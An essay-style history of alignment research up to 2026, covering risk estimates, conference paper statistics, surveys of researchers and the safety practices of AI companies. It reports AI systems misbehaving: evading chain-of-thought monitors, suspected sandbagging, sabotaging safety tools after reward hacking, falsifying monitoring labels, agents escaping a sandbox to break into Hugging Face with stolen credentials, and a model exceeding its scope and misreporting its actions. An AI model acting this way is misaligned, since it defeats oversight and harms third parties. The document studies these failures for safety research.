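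Another is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger identified three ways this might fail, and he reassessed them in November 2025.

The first was that pretraining alone might produce a model with harmful goals. He had put the chance of this being catastrophic at 5 to 10%, but lowered it to 1 to 5% after larger pretrained models continued to act as predictors of text.

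The second was that reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned from text, a possibility Hubinger had put at 10 to 15%. He thinks the reward hacking experiments showed this happening, but in a form that was easy to detect, because the models wrote their bad intentions in their chains of thought and researchers could expose them with invented scenarios. A weak model may imitate an evil computer from fiction, which is easy to spot. Hubinger expects a stronger model to do better by imitating its best guess at a real superintelligence, which might hide its aims well.

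The third worried him most, at 20 to 25%. Companies will want AI that can pursue a goal for months, such as running a business. Training for this rewards gaining money and influence and avoiding shutdown. It might produce an agent with its own long-term goals, and that agent would have a reason to appear aligned so that further training does not change those goals. He thought companies had done too little of this training for the problem to show.

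Hubinger still sees a use for alignment midtraining. He hopes developers can teach a model about all the good qualities they want, reward the ones they can check, and get the others as a side effect. Baines and colleagues tested something close to this with the two clauses their examples left out, and their 53% result suggests that developers can't yet rely on it.

A commenter on Hubinger's essay disagreed that there is little evidence about the hard part. The commenter argued that existing AI shows that intelligence does not always lead to ruthless pursuit of a goal, and that reinforcement learning selects only weakly for such behaviour. The first point counts against the idea that capable systems must be dangerous, but it is less relevant to agents trained for months-long goals, because Hubinger's argument concerns what that extra training would select for.

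Anthropic's success in reducing blackmail supports his view that companies can train away faults they can see, but they have not yet removed all of these faults. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented case studies of advanced models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. Because researchers caught these cases, they are stronger evidence against the claim that current models are well aligned than against the claim that their faults are detectable.

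OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was less likely to violate security and safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But when testers instructed it to evade the systems that monitor its chain of thought, it sometimes succeeded, perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

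Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model secretly and deliberately underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an additional one. If monitoring is unreliable, the company has to judge alignment largely from the model's behavior in tests.

A LessWrong review of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) criticizes both OpenAI and Anthropic for drawing general conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday tasks. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was deliberately doing badly on safety-related tasks it disliked. This is only a suspicion, but if he is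 right, researchers already face a mild form of the problem Hubinger expected, in which they can't tell from a model's work whether it is trying.

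## Papers, authors and opinions: how far the communities have mixed (2019 to 2026)

A company can make alignment part of building its models even if alignment and capability researchers have little in common. Publication records give some evidence of who these researchers are and whom they work with, and surveys give some evidence of what they believe.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where reviewers accept 20 to 30% of submissions. In 2026, a group of researchers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019 and sort the papers into four classes: AI safety, reliability (including truthfulness and ways to explain a model's output), ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class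 is somewhat broader than alignment because it also covers misuse, such as attempts to get dangerous information out of a chatbot.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1 |
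| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3 |

The conferences' rapid growth explains little of the increase. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share of all conference papers, there would have been about 40 in 2026 instead of 999.

The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024. Papers take months to write and review, so the timing fits the idea that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew researchers to the subject. The counts don't show whether they came because they were worried about AI or because they found chatbots interesting to jailbreak, retrain and take apart.

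Most of the new papers came from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. The group searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, AI companies, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each one employed an author, had supported the work, or was only mentioned. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had an author employed by a listed organisation or support from one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the group could retrieve did, or 16%. The listed organisations therefore account for only about 15% of the increase.

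The group estimates that it missed about a tenth of the connections, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. The 2019 share is less reliable, because one paper more or less would have changed it by 11 percentage points. But the 2026 share is also low compared with the whole period, in which about 26% of the safety papers had a connection.

This could mean that mainstream researchers are taking up the questions alignment researchers care about, or that they have kept their old subjects and begun to describe them as safety. A model given only titles and abstracts depends heavily on how authors present their work. Ngo had raised this concern when he warned against funding people for using the right words.

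### Which problems they work on

The language model also assigned every safety paper to one of 17 subfields. These are the larger subfields and a few small ones that matter for the comparison with capability research.

| Subfield | What researchers do | Papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
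| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 286 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people can't easily judge | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could do serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch models for signs of misbehaviour | 53 |
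| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people about their aims | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Develop theory of the kind MIRI did | 27 |
| AI control | Limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 9 |
| Model organisms | Build models with a deliberate fault in order to study it | 5 |

The four largest subfields contain 73% of the papers. Someone can work in any of them without believing that AI might take over, and much of the work is useful for other purposes. Interpretability research contributed to better language model designs, such as H3 and Hyena. The alignment training papers presumably include many variations on RLHF, which also makes chatbots more pleasant to use.

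Only 48 papers, about 2% of the total, are labelled as scheming and deception, control, or model organisms. These subfields deal most directly with a model that hides its aims, the possibility that worries Hubinger most. The number of papers on these topics is probably higher, because each paper has only one label. A paper that uses interpretability to detect lying, for example, might be labelled as either interpretability or deception.

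The choice of conferences matters more. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, while ethics researchers have two large ones. Partly for this reason, safety researchers who want peer review often submit to the same conferences as capability researchers. Many other safety researchers publish their results in preprints, company reports and forum posts.

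The table of yearly counts therefore measures how far safety research has entered mainstream machine learning, and it leaves out a large part of the field. The specialist organisations probably produce much of the missing work, so their share of all safety research should be higher than 16%.

### Companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers by institution instead of by conference. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They found most of these by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", and took others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

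Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. The totals below use this method.

| | Safety and reliability papers | Other generative AI papers | All | Safety share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 255 | 1,272 | 1,527 | 17 |
| Universities | 438 | 3,140 | 3,578 | 12 |

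(Strauss and colleagues label the second column "All Generative AI", but it reaches their totals only when the safety papers are added. Anyone who divides 255 by 1,272 will get 20%, which is too high.)

These shares are larger than the conference shares, mostly because the two projects counted different things. Strauss and colleagues included papers on privacy, social bias and public policy in "safety and reliability", and compared that category only with other work on generative AI. The conference count has a narrower definition of safety and covers all of machine learning.

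Companies thus devoted a larger share of their published work to safety than universities did, but this is weak evidence of what they do privately. If a company stops publishing its best capability research to keep it from competitors, safety will make up a larger share of its papers even if its staff do the same work as before. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind has been holding back research for competitive reasons.

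Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each received many more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities, which suggests that the companies' safety work had far more influence. The real gap is probably even larger, because the data leave out the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. All the companies' papers in the data, on every subject, had about 120,000 in total. The most widely cited safety research therefore comes largely from the organisations that build the most capable models.

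Strauss and colleagues were surprised by how few papers had authors from both a company and a university. They add that people constantly move between the two, which a count of joint papers does not record.

### Who writes with whom

In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. If two communities have merged, many lines should run between them, and a short chain of collaborators should connect a person in one to a person in the other.

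Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, drew such a network for AI safety and AI ethics. They use "ethics" to mean research on fairness, accountability and the harm AI already does, especially to disadvantaged groups. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 on safety, ethics or both. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two.

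A reported 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same community, compared with about 51% if the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random.

The separation is smaller than it sounds, however. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Together, these give the overall 83.1% if one ignores every collaboration that involves a mixed author. The calculation thus seems to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network and are the people most likely to connect the two communities. But one stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, so many of them may not really work on both subjects.

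Roytburg and Miller also looked at chains of collaborators. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other in five steps. To see whether this was unusual, they randomly shuffled the labels in the same network and got 21.5%, a clear but modest difference.

They also describe the connections as fragile, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities. With shuffled labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to safety and ethics and reflects how a few prolific people connect most scientific networks.

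Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the same divide by looking at what papers discuss. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how much each engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Many of these papers may have had no reason to mention the other field, since a paper on a new jailbreak can be good without discussing fairness in hiring.

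Neither study maps alignment researchers against capability researchers, so neither can show whether the two communities have merged, and the 83.1% figure doesn't answer that question. Safety researchers could be far from ethics researchers but close to the people who train large models. This is at least plausible, because safety researchers and model trainers share conferences.

A map of alignment and capability authors would also be harder to draw. Someone would have to classify each paper as alignment or capability research, and RLHF papers could count as either. A company's report on a new model may list much of its research staff as authors, which would link all of them to one another. Giving each author fractional credit would weaken these links but not remove them.

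Co-authorship also misses some of the contact that matters most. The H3 team, for example, could use Anthropic's findings without writing a paper with Anthropic, and two people at the same company may discuss their work every day and never publish together. The early OpenAI papers do show clear overlap, since most of the people who wrote the 2019 paper on RLHF also worked on GPT-2 or GPT-3. That is good evidence about one small group, but it doesn't measure the whole field.

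### Fellowships

Many newcomers enter AI safety through a fellowship, in which they spend some months on a research project under an experienced mentor. The group that classified the conference papers named one of these fellowships, MATS, as the leading organisation on 48 of them, more than any other organisation. The Canadian institute Mila had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42.

That ranking depends on how the group credited papers. It counted a fellowship as the host even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements, but counted a company only if it led the work. When the group instead counted every paper with at least one author from an organisation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The two counts differ partly because company researchers often mentor or join projects that other people lead. So a fellow may learn alignment research from someone at a company that also trains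 the most capable models.

Fellowships may also lead to jobs at those companies. One leader in the field complained in 2026 that most fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs, but thought this was fine as long as the field also did other things. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* introduces a dataset that could be used to test the claim, covering more than 600 former fellows, over 200 of them from MATS. The paper leaves open which programmes send the most people to which companies, and how many former fellows still work on safety one, two or three years later.

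Even a complete count would need a definition of safety work. If a former fellow joins Anthropic and helps train its next model, some people would say she has stayed in the field and others that she has left. One early estimate found that a surprisingly high share of fellows stayed, but the person who made it said they had judged the cases by eye, without a formal definition.

By one applicant guide's estimate, more than 80% of full-time safety researchers do empirical work, mostly experiments on transformers. This work requires many of the same programming skills as capability research, which makes it easier to move between the two fields.

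### What alignment researchers think of capability research

People who publish at the same conferences can still disapprove of each other's work. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in 2024, reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and promised a $40 donation for each eligible reply. About 80% of the respondents had funding for their research, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

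Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. AE Studio's essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes two of the statements. About 70% of respondents disagreed somewhat or strongly that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and about 65% disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals".

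AE Studio then asked the same people what they thought the alignment community as a whole believed. Respondents expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capability work than they were.

Both statements are so strong, however, that disagreeing with them commits a person to very little. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so an alignment researcher who agreed with the first statement would have to oppose most of the field, probably including their own work. Even Soares, who supported interpretability research, could have rejected both statements and still considered capability research extremely dangerous. AE Studio would have learned more by asking how much capability a researcher would accept in exchange for a given improvement in safety, or which results they would refuse to publish. Two respondents told AE Studio that they found the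 phrasing of the original questions unclear.

The wording of the statements is a weaker explanation for why people misjudged their colleagues, since they gave their own views and estimated the community's views on the same statements. Perhaps the people who worry most about capability gains also write most about them. The dispute over RLHF took place largely on public forums, and someone who learned about the field there might easily conclude that most alignment researchers shared Habryka's view.

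AE Studio suggests another reason for the respondents' own answers, which is that alignment researchers see capability research moving so fast that their work will hardly speed it up. This resembles Christiano's defence of RLHF, but it is a guess, because AE Studio did not ask respondents for their reasons.

More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and they generally did not think alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI. A researcher can consistently use capable models, accept that some alignment methods improve them, and still want companies to build the next ones more slowly.

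One commenter, who had given up on the survey because it was too long, thought the people who finished it would be those with less experience and more free time. AE Studio replied that about three quarters of respondents had been doing alignment work for more than a year, and that they included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But AE Studio lists an organisation if even one employee took part, so the survey is weak evidence on whether alignment researchers inside the large companies think differently from those outside.

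### What other AI researchers think of safety

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mainly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Some were experts only in a loose sense, since one year of professional experience or a graduate course in machine learning was enough to qualify.

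The table gives average agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
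| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

All three groups tended to reject the last statement, people in industry most firmly. Only 17% of all respondents agreed with it. This suggests that capability researchers have little hostility to safety work, but the statement combines two claims, so someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth it has no clear way to answer.

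The groups disagreed far more about how great the danger is. Academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, while safety researchers strongly disagreed. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks. Many evidently think the risks deserve attention without thinking that the danger is great.

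The averages for safety researchers need particular caution. Each is a multiple of one-seventh, so the group probably had only seven members. Most of the members came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that Field also attended, so they are a poor sample of safety researchers in general.

Many respondents did not know the terms alignment researchers use. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. People who knew these terms tended to worry more. About whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well thought we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

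Field suggests that many sceptics may not know the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment, which could also explain the connection. His survey asked respondents for their opinions before and after they read one of four short texts, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. A short extract is a weak test, but the result counts against the simpler version of Field's explanation and gives no sign that better information would quickly bring the two groups together.

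### Surveys in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, many of them leaders of AI safety organisations. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences, about 40% of those who answered gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI. The two surveys used different questions, but it is safe to say that the leaders were more worried, which is unsurprising because people who think the risk is small rarely end up running an organisation to reduce it.

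When the leaders were asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy and government policy came near the top. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a misaligned AI taking over (−0.14) and clearly towards spending more on the risk of people using AI to seize power (+0.78). Those who expected AGI by 2032, however, wanted more spending on the risk of a misaligned AI taking over.

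These answers concern where the next dollar should go, so someone who considers technical alignment vital might still think other work is more neglected. One critic objected that the organisers had invited mainly one circle of thinkers and had recommended essays that argued for some of the same priorities. The organisers replied that attendees had voted for many of those essays, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. If the results are at all typical, some leaders of the safety community want to put more effort into politics just as mainstream researchers are taking up technical alignment work.

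A few months later, CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion to all beings that can suffer, asked a panel of 14 researchers 14 questions. It also asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum 15 questions, and they cast 1,444 votes. By one reader's count, about five of the panellists worked mainly on animals or on the possible suffering of AIs, so the panel does not represent alignment researchers in general. Neither of these 2026 surveys repeated AE Studio's questions about whether alignment and capability research are compatible.

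One of CaML's questions was about interpretability, the research that the two communities share most easily and the most popular safety subject at the machine-learning conferences. CaML asked whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. Of the forum readers who voted, 84% thought they would, while the panel was almost evenly divided. One panellist thought it would happen only if developers trained a model hard against the tools or gave it a great deal of control over training. Many people who worry about deceptive AI evidently doubt that interpretability will be enough to detect it.

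## Alignment teams inside the companies that build the models (2015 to 2026)

Many of the people who worry most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. They usually argue that alignment researchers need access to the most capable models and some influence over how companies use them. Their critics reply that these companies have sped up the race to build advanced AI, and that commercial pressure determines which alignment work gets done.

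### Companies founded out of worry

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good, and enormous damage if people built or used it badly. They wanted a leading laboratory that would put everyone's interests ahead of its own and not have to earn a return for investors. They also planned to publish most of their work. Musk reasoned that if many people had powerful AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest.

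Openness protects against monopoly but does much less to protect against an AI that nobody can control. In January 2016, Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, told the other founders by email that the laboratory should become less open as it came closer to building AI.

OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it had to build cutting-edge systems as well as study them, because arguing for safety from outside would not be enough. It also warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. If another project with similar values and a concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help it, though OpenAI would judge whether a project qualified. A year later, it set up a company that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns, because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing.

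Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. He told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group had believed models would keep improving, with almost no end in sight, as developers gave them more computing power. He said they had also believed that scale would not be enough, because somebody had to give the models good values.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding DeepMind and the other two companies.

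### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems, such as deception, might appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers without such models could hardly study them. Some alignment methods also need a capable model. In debate, for example, a model that argues badly doesn't help the judge. Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones.

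The history of RLHF supports the last two points. Christiano found that the techniques he hoped to build on RLHF needed much larger models than he had expected, and Anthropic's early experiments gave opposite results for small and large models.

Instead of building the largest models themselves, alignment researchers could study other companies' models as outside evaluators, or work on open models, as most of the researchers who measured the safety tax did. Hendrycks and Mazeika had advised safety researchers to let others build the more capable systems. Anthropic's case for building them therefore also depends on how much access outsiders would get, which has been in dispute ever since.

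Anthropic acknowledged that its plan could speed up AI. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the attention that ChatGPT got that November. But one company's restraint achieved little, since the race began a few months later anyway.

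*Core Views* also divides alignment research into "alignment capabilities," which are methods for training models to behave well, and "alignment science," which tests whether those methods work. A company can sell the results of better training, but finding out that the training doesn't work mostly costs it money.

Anthropic said that if alignment proved practically impossible, it should stop trying to solve the problem and instead collect the evidence, warn others and push for a halt to AI development.

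### The objection that they fed the race

Musk has said he helped start OpenAI partly because he did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over how it was developing AI. Both times, people who distrusted the leading laboratory founded another, and the same reasoning would justify more companies whose founders believe they are more careful than the existing ones.

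An invented example shows what it would take for the reasoning to be right. Suppose the existing companies would run a 30% risk of disaster in building very powerful AI. A more careful company joins them, and the added competition makes the others hurry, which raises their risk to 35%. The newcomer's own risk is 15%, and it has a one in four chance of getting there first. The total is then

0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 35% = 30%,

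exactly what it was before. A newcomer with half the original risk has made no difference. It needs a better chance of winning, or it has to hurry its rivals less, and its founders are probably not the best judges of either.

The sum leaves out any good influence on rivals, which Anthropic has always counted as part of its purpose. There is some evidence of such influence. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the safeguards on each model to how dangerous the model might be. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

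Competitors can also lead a company to loosen its precautions. When OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics singled out this clause, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk did not meaningfully increase, but the clause still makes its precautions depend partly on its least careful competitor.

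### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. The company called this superalignment and gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then have many copies of it do most of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

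The words "so far" meant that OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power. If its total doubled every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would be a tenth of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. The promise was still very large by the standards of alignment research.

In its best-known experiment, the team studied how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do, using a weak model in place of the people. The researchers had a model of about GPT-2's ability label a set of language tasks, often wrongly, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 did better than the weak model, so it was not merely imitating it. When the researchers changed the training so that GPT-4 could stick to its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level. It did much worse at predicting which answers people prefer, which is a reward model's job in RLHF.

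The result also interests capability researchers because it concerns how to get a strong model to use what it already knows. But the work was meant for a future problem, and no customer was asking for a solution.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Sutskever changed sides, and Altman returned within five days. The board did not give safety as its reason, so the dispute was not simply between alignment and profit. It showed that the nonprofit board had little power once the employees and Microsoft, the main investor, opposed it.

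Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

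*Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised 20%. In reply to Leike, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

OpenAI was still doing alignment research. It continued to train models with human feedback, and later that year it published deliberative alignment, which improved the product. But according to Leike, the company gave less priority to preparing for models that did not exist yet.

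Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to continue similar work, and Schulman followed in August 2024. Schulman also said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but unlike Leike, he said that OpenAI's leaders had backed such research and that he was not leaving for lack of support.

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, also left that autumn, citing limits on what he could publish as one reason, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. By June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had counted at least ten people who quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Ten is a tiny share of these companies' staff, though the count can't include people with similar concerns who left quietly or stayed to argue.

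### Which safety topics pay

Delaney and colleagues looked for the same pressures in what companies publish. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic. Their definition of safe AI development covers misuse as well as alignment. For each topic, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its models more useful.

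They left out the values of founders and staff because they could not tell how concern about AI risk would affect the choice of topic. They also thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

| Topic | Papers | What a company gains or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | More helpful models and fewer offensive answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Clues to better designs; attracts technical staff |
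| Robustness | 10 | Models that customers can use where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Limits on power-seeking may make agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Fewer false answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little for current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Bad publicity and possible legal liability |
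| Safety among many AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate better, but unclear blame when they fail |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | Wider use of models that might be misaligned, but awkward publicity |

Nearly 40% of the papers concern human feedback, the area with the most obvious benefit to products. Even in this area, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods close to RLHF, which bring benefits quickly, over debate and other ideas that need years of work.

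Limiting power-seeking shows most clearly how a safety goal can conflict with a commercial one. A company that sells an AI to manage supply chains wants it to plan far ahead and pursue its objective persistently. Those tendencies worry people like Hubinger, but a model trained to curb them might be worth less.

Model organisms carry a different risk. A company that has built a deceptive model for research can't easily claim later that it didn't know its products might deceive people. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court might then be more likely to find the company negligent.

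They expected three topics to remain neglected: model organisms, safety among many AI systems, and safety by design, which looks for alternatives to today's neural networks. They suggested that these areas might progress slowly without funding from governments, universities or charities, but recommended no particular grants.

Their incentive analysis is plausible, but the paper counts support it less than they seem to. Companies can publish little on a topic because it is unprofitable, or because it is so profitable that they keep the work secret. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that companies would gain a lot from more honest models and might keep that research from competitors. Control had hardly had time to produce any papers, since Redwood Research and its collaborators named the approach only in December 2023. The same topics were rare at the main machine-learning conferences, where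 most authors have no product to sell, so something besides profit must be keeping researchers away.

Anthropic is the main exception to the commercial pattern. It wrote most of the interpretability papers, and its researchers pioneered work on model organisms. Delaney and colleagues thought the company might continue that work even against its interests, and it did. In its 2025 reward hacking experiments, a model learned to cheat and then sabotaged safety tools. The results brought the kind of publicity that a company would normally avoid.

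A company that writes its own safety evaluations benefits from passing them, so it has an incentive to make them easy. Outside evaluators may have the same incentive if companies choose whom to hire, as auditors do when they want to keep a client. In 2026 a company failed one of its own tests, and people could see what followed.

### A failed test delays a product

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original safety framework obsolete for models able to hack on their own.

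Work on stronger models paused only briefly. OpenAI told reporters that it began training on 28 August a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best model at the time.

One month later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, one tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done.

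OpenAI gave up a real improvement in capability when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. In Leike's terms, the alignment tax was a delay of about a month, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

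This changes the incentives inside the company. If a model can miss its release date because it fails on alignment, the people responsible for the product need the alignment researchers to succeed while there is still time to fix the training. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares the ideal to the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that AI is far from that standard. In November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests both before staff use a model internally and before its release, and OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

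A cautious company with no interest in alignment might also have held the model back. Both failed tests concerned faults that customers would notice, since a business does not want an agent that opens systems it was told to leave alone and then gives a false account of it. After the Hugging Face break-in, with politicians asking questions and a share offering ahead, a second incident would also have been very damaging. The case would be stronger evidence of an interest in alignment if OpenAI had held back a model that customers liked and that failed only a test for something they would never see.

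Readable reasoning is one such property. In September 2026, OpenAI and outside researchers publicly disagreed about how well anyone could monitor GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, although people on both sides had signed the 2025 appeal to preserve this kind of monitoring (TNW, 2026).

### What outsiders may know

Outsiders need to see the evidence before they can judge a dispute like that. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The US congressman Casar had asked for the logs of several incidents, but in September he wrote to Altman that OpenAI had failed to release them and that its response was insufficient (Casar, 2026).

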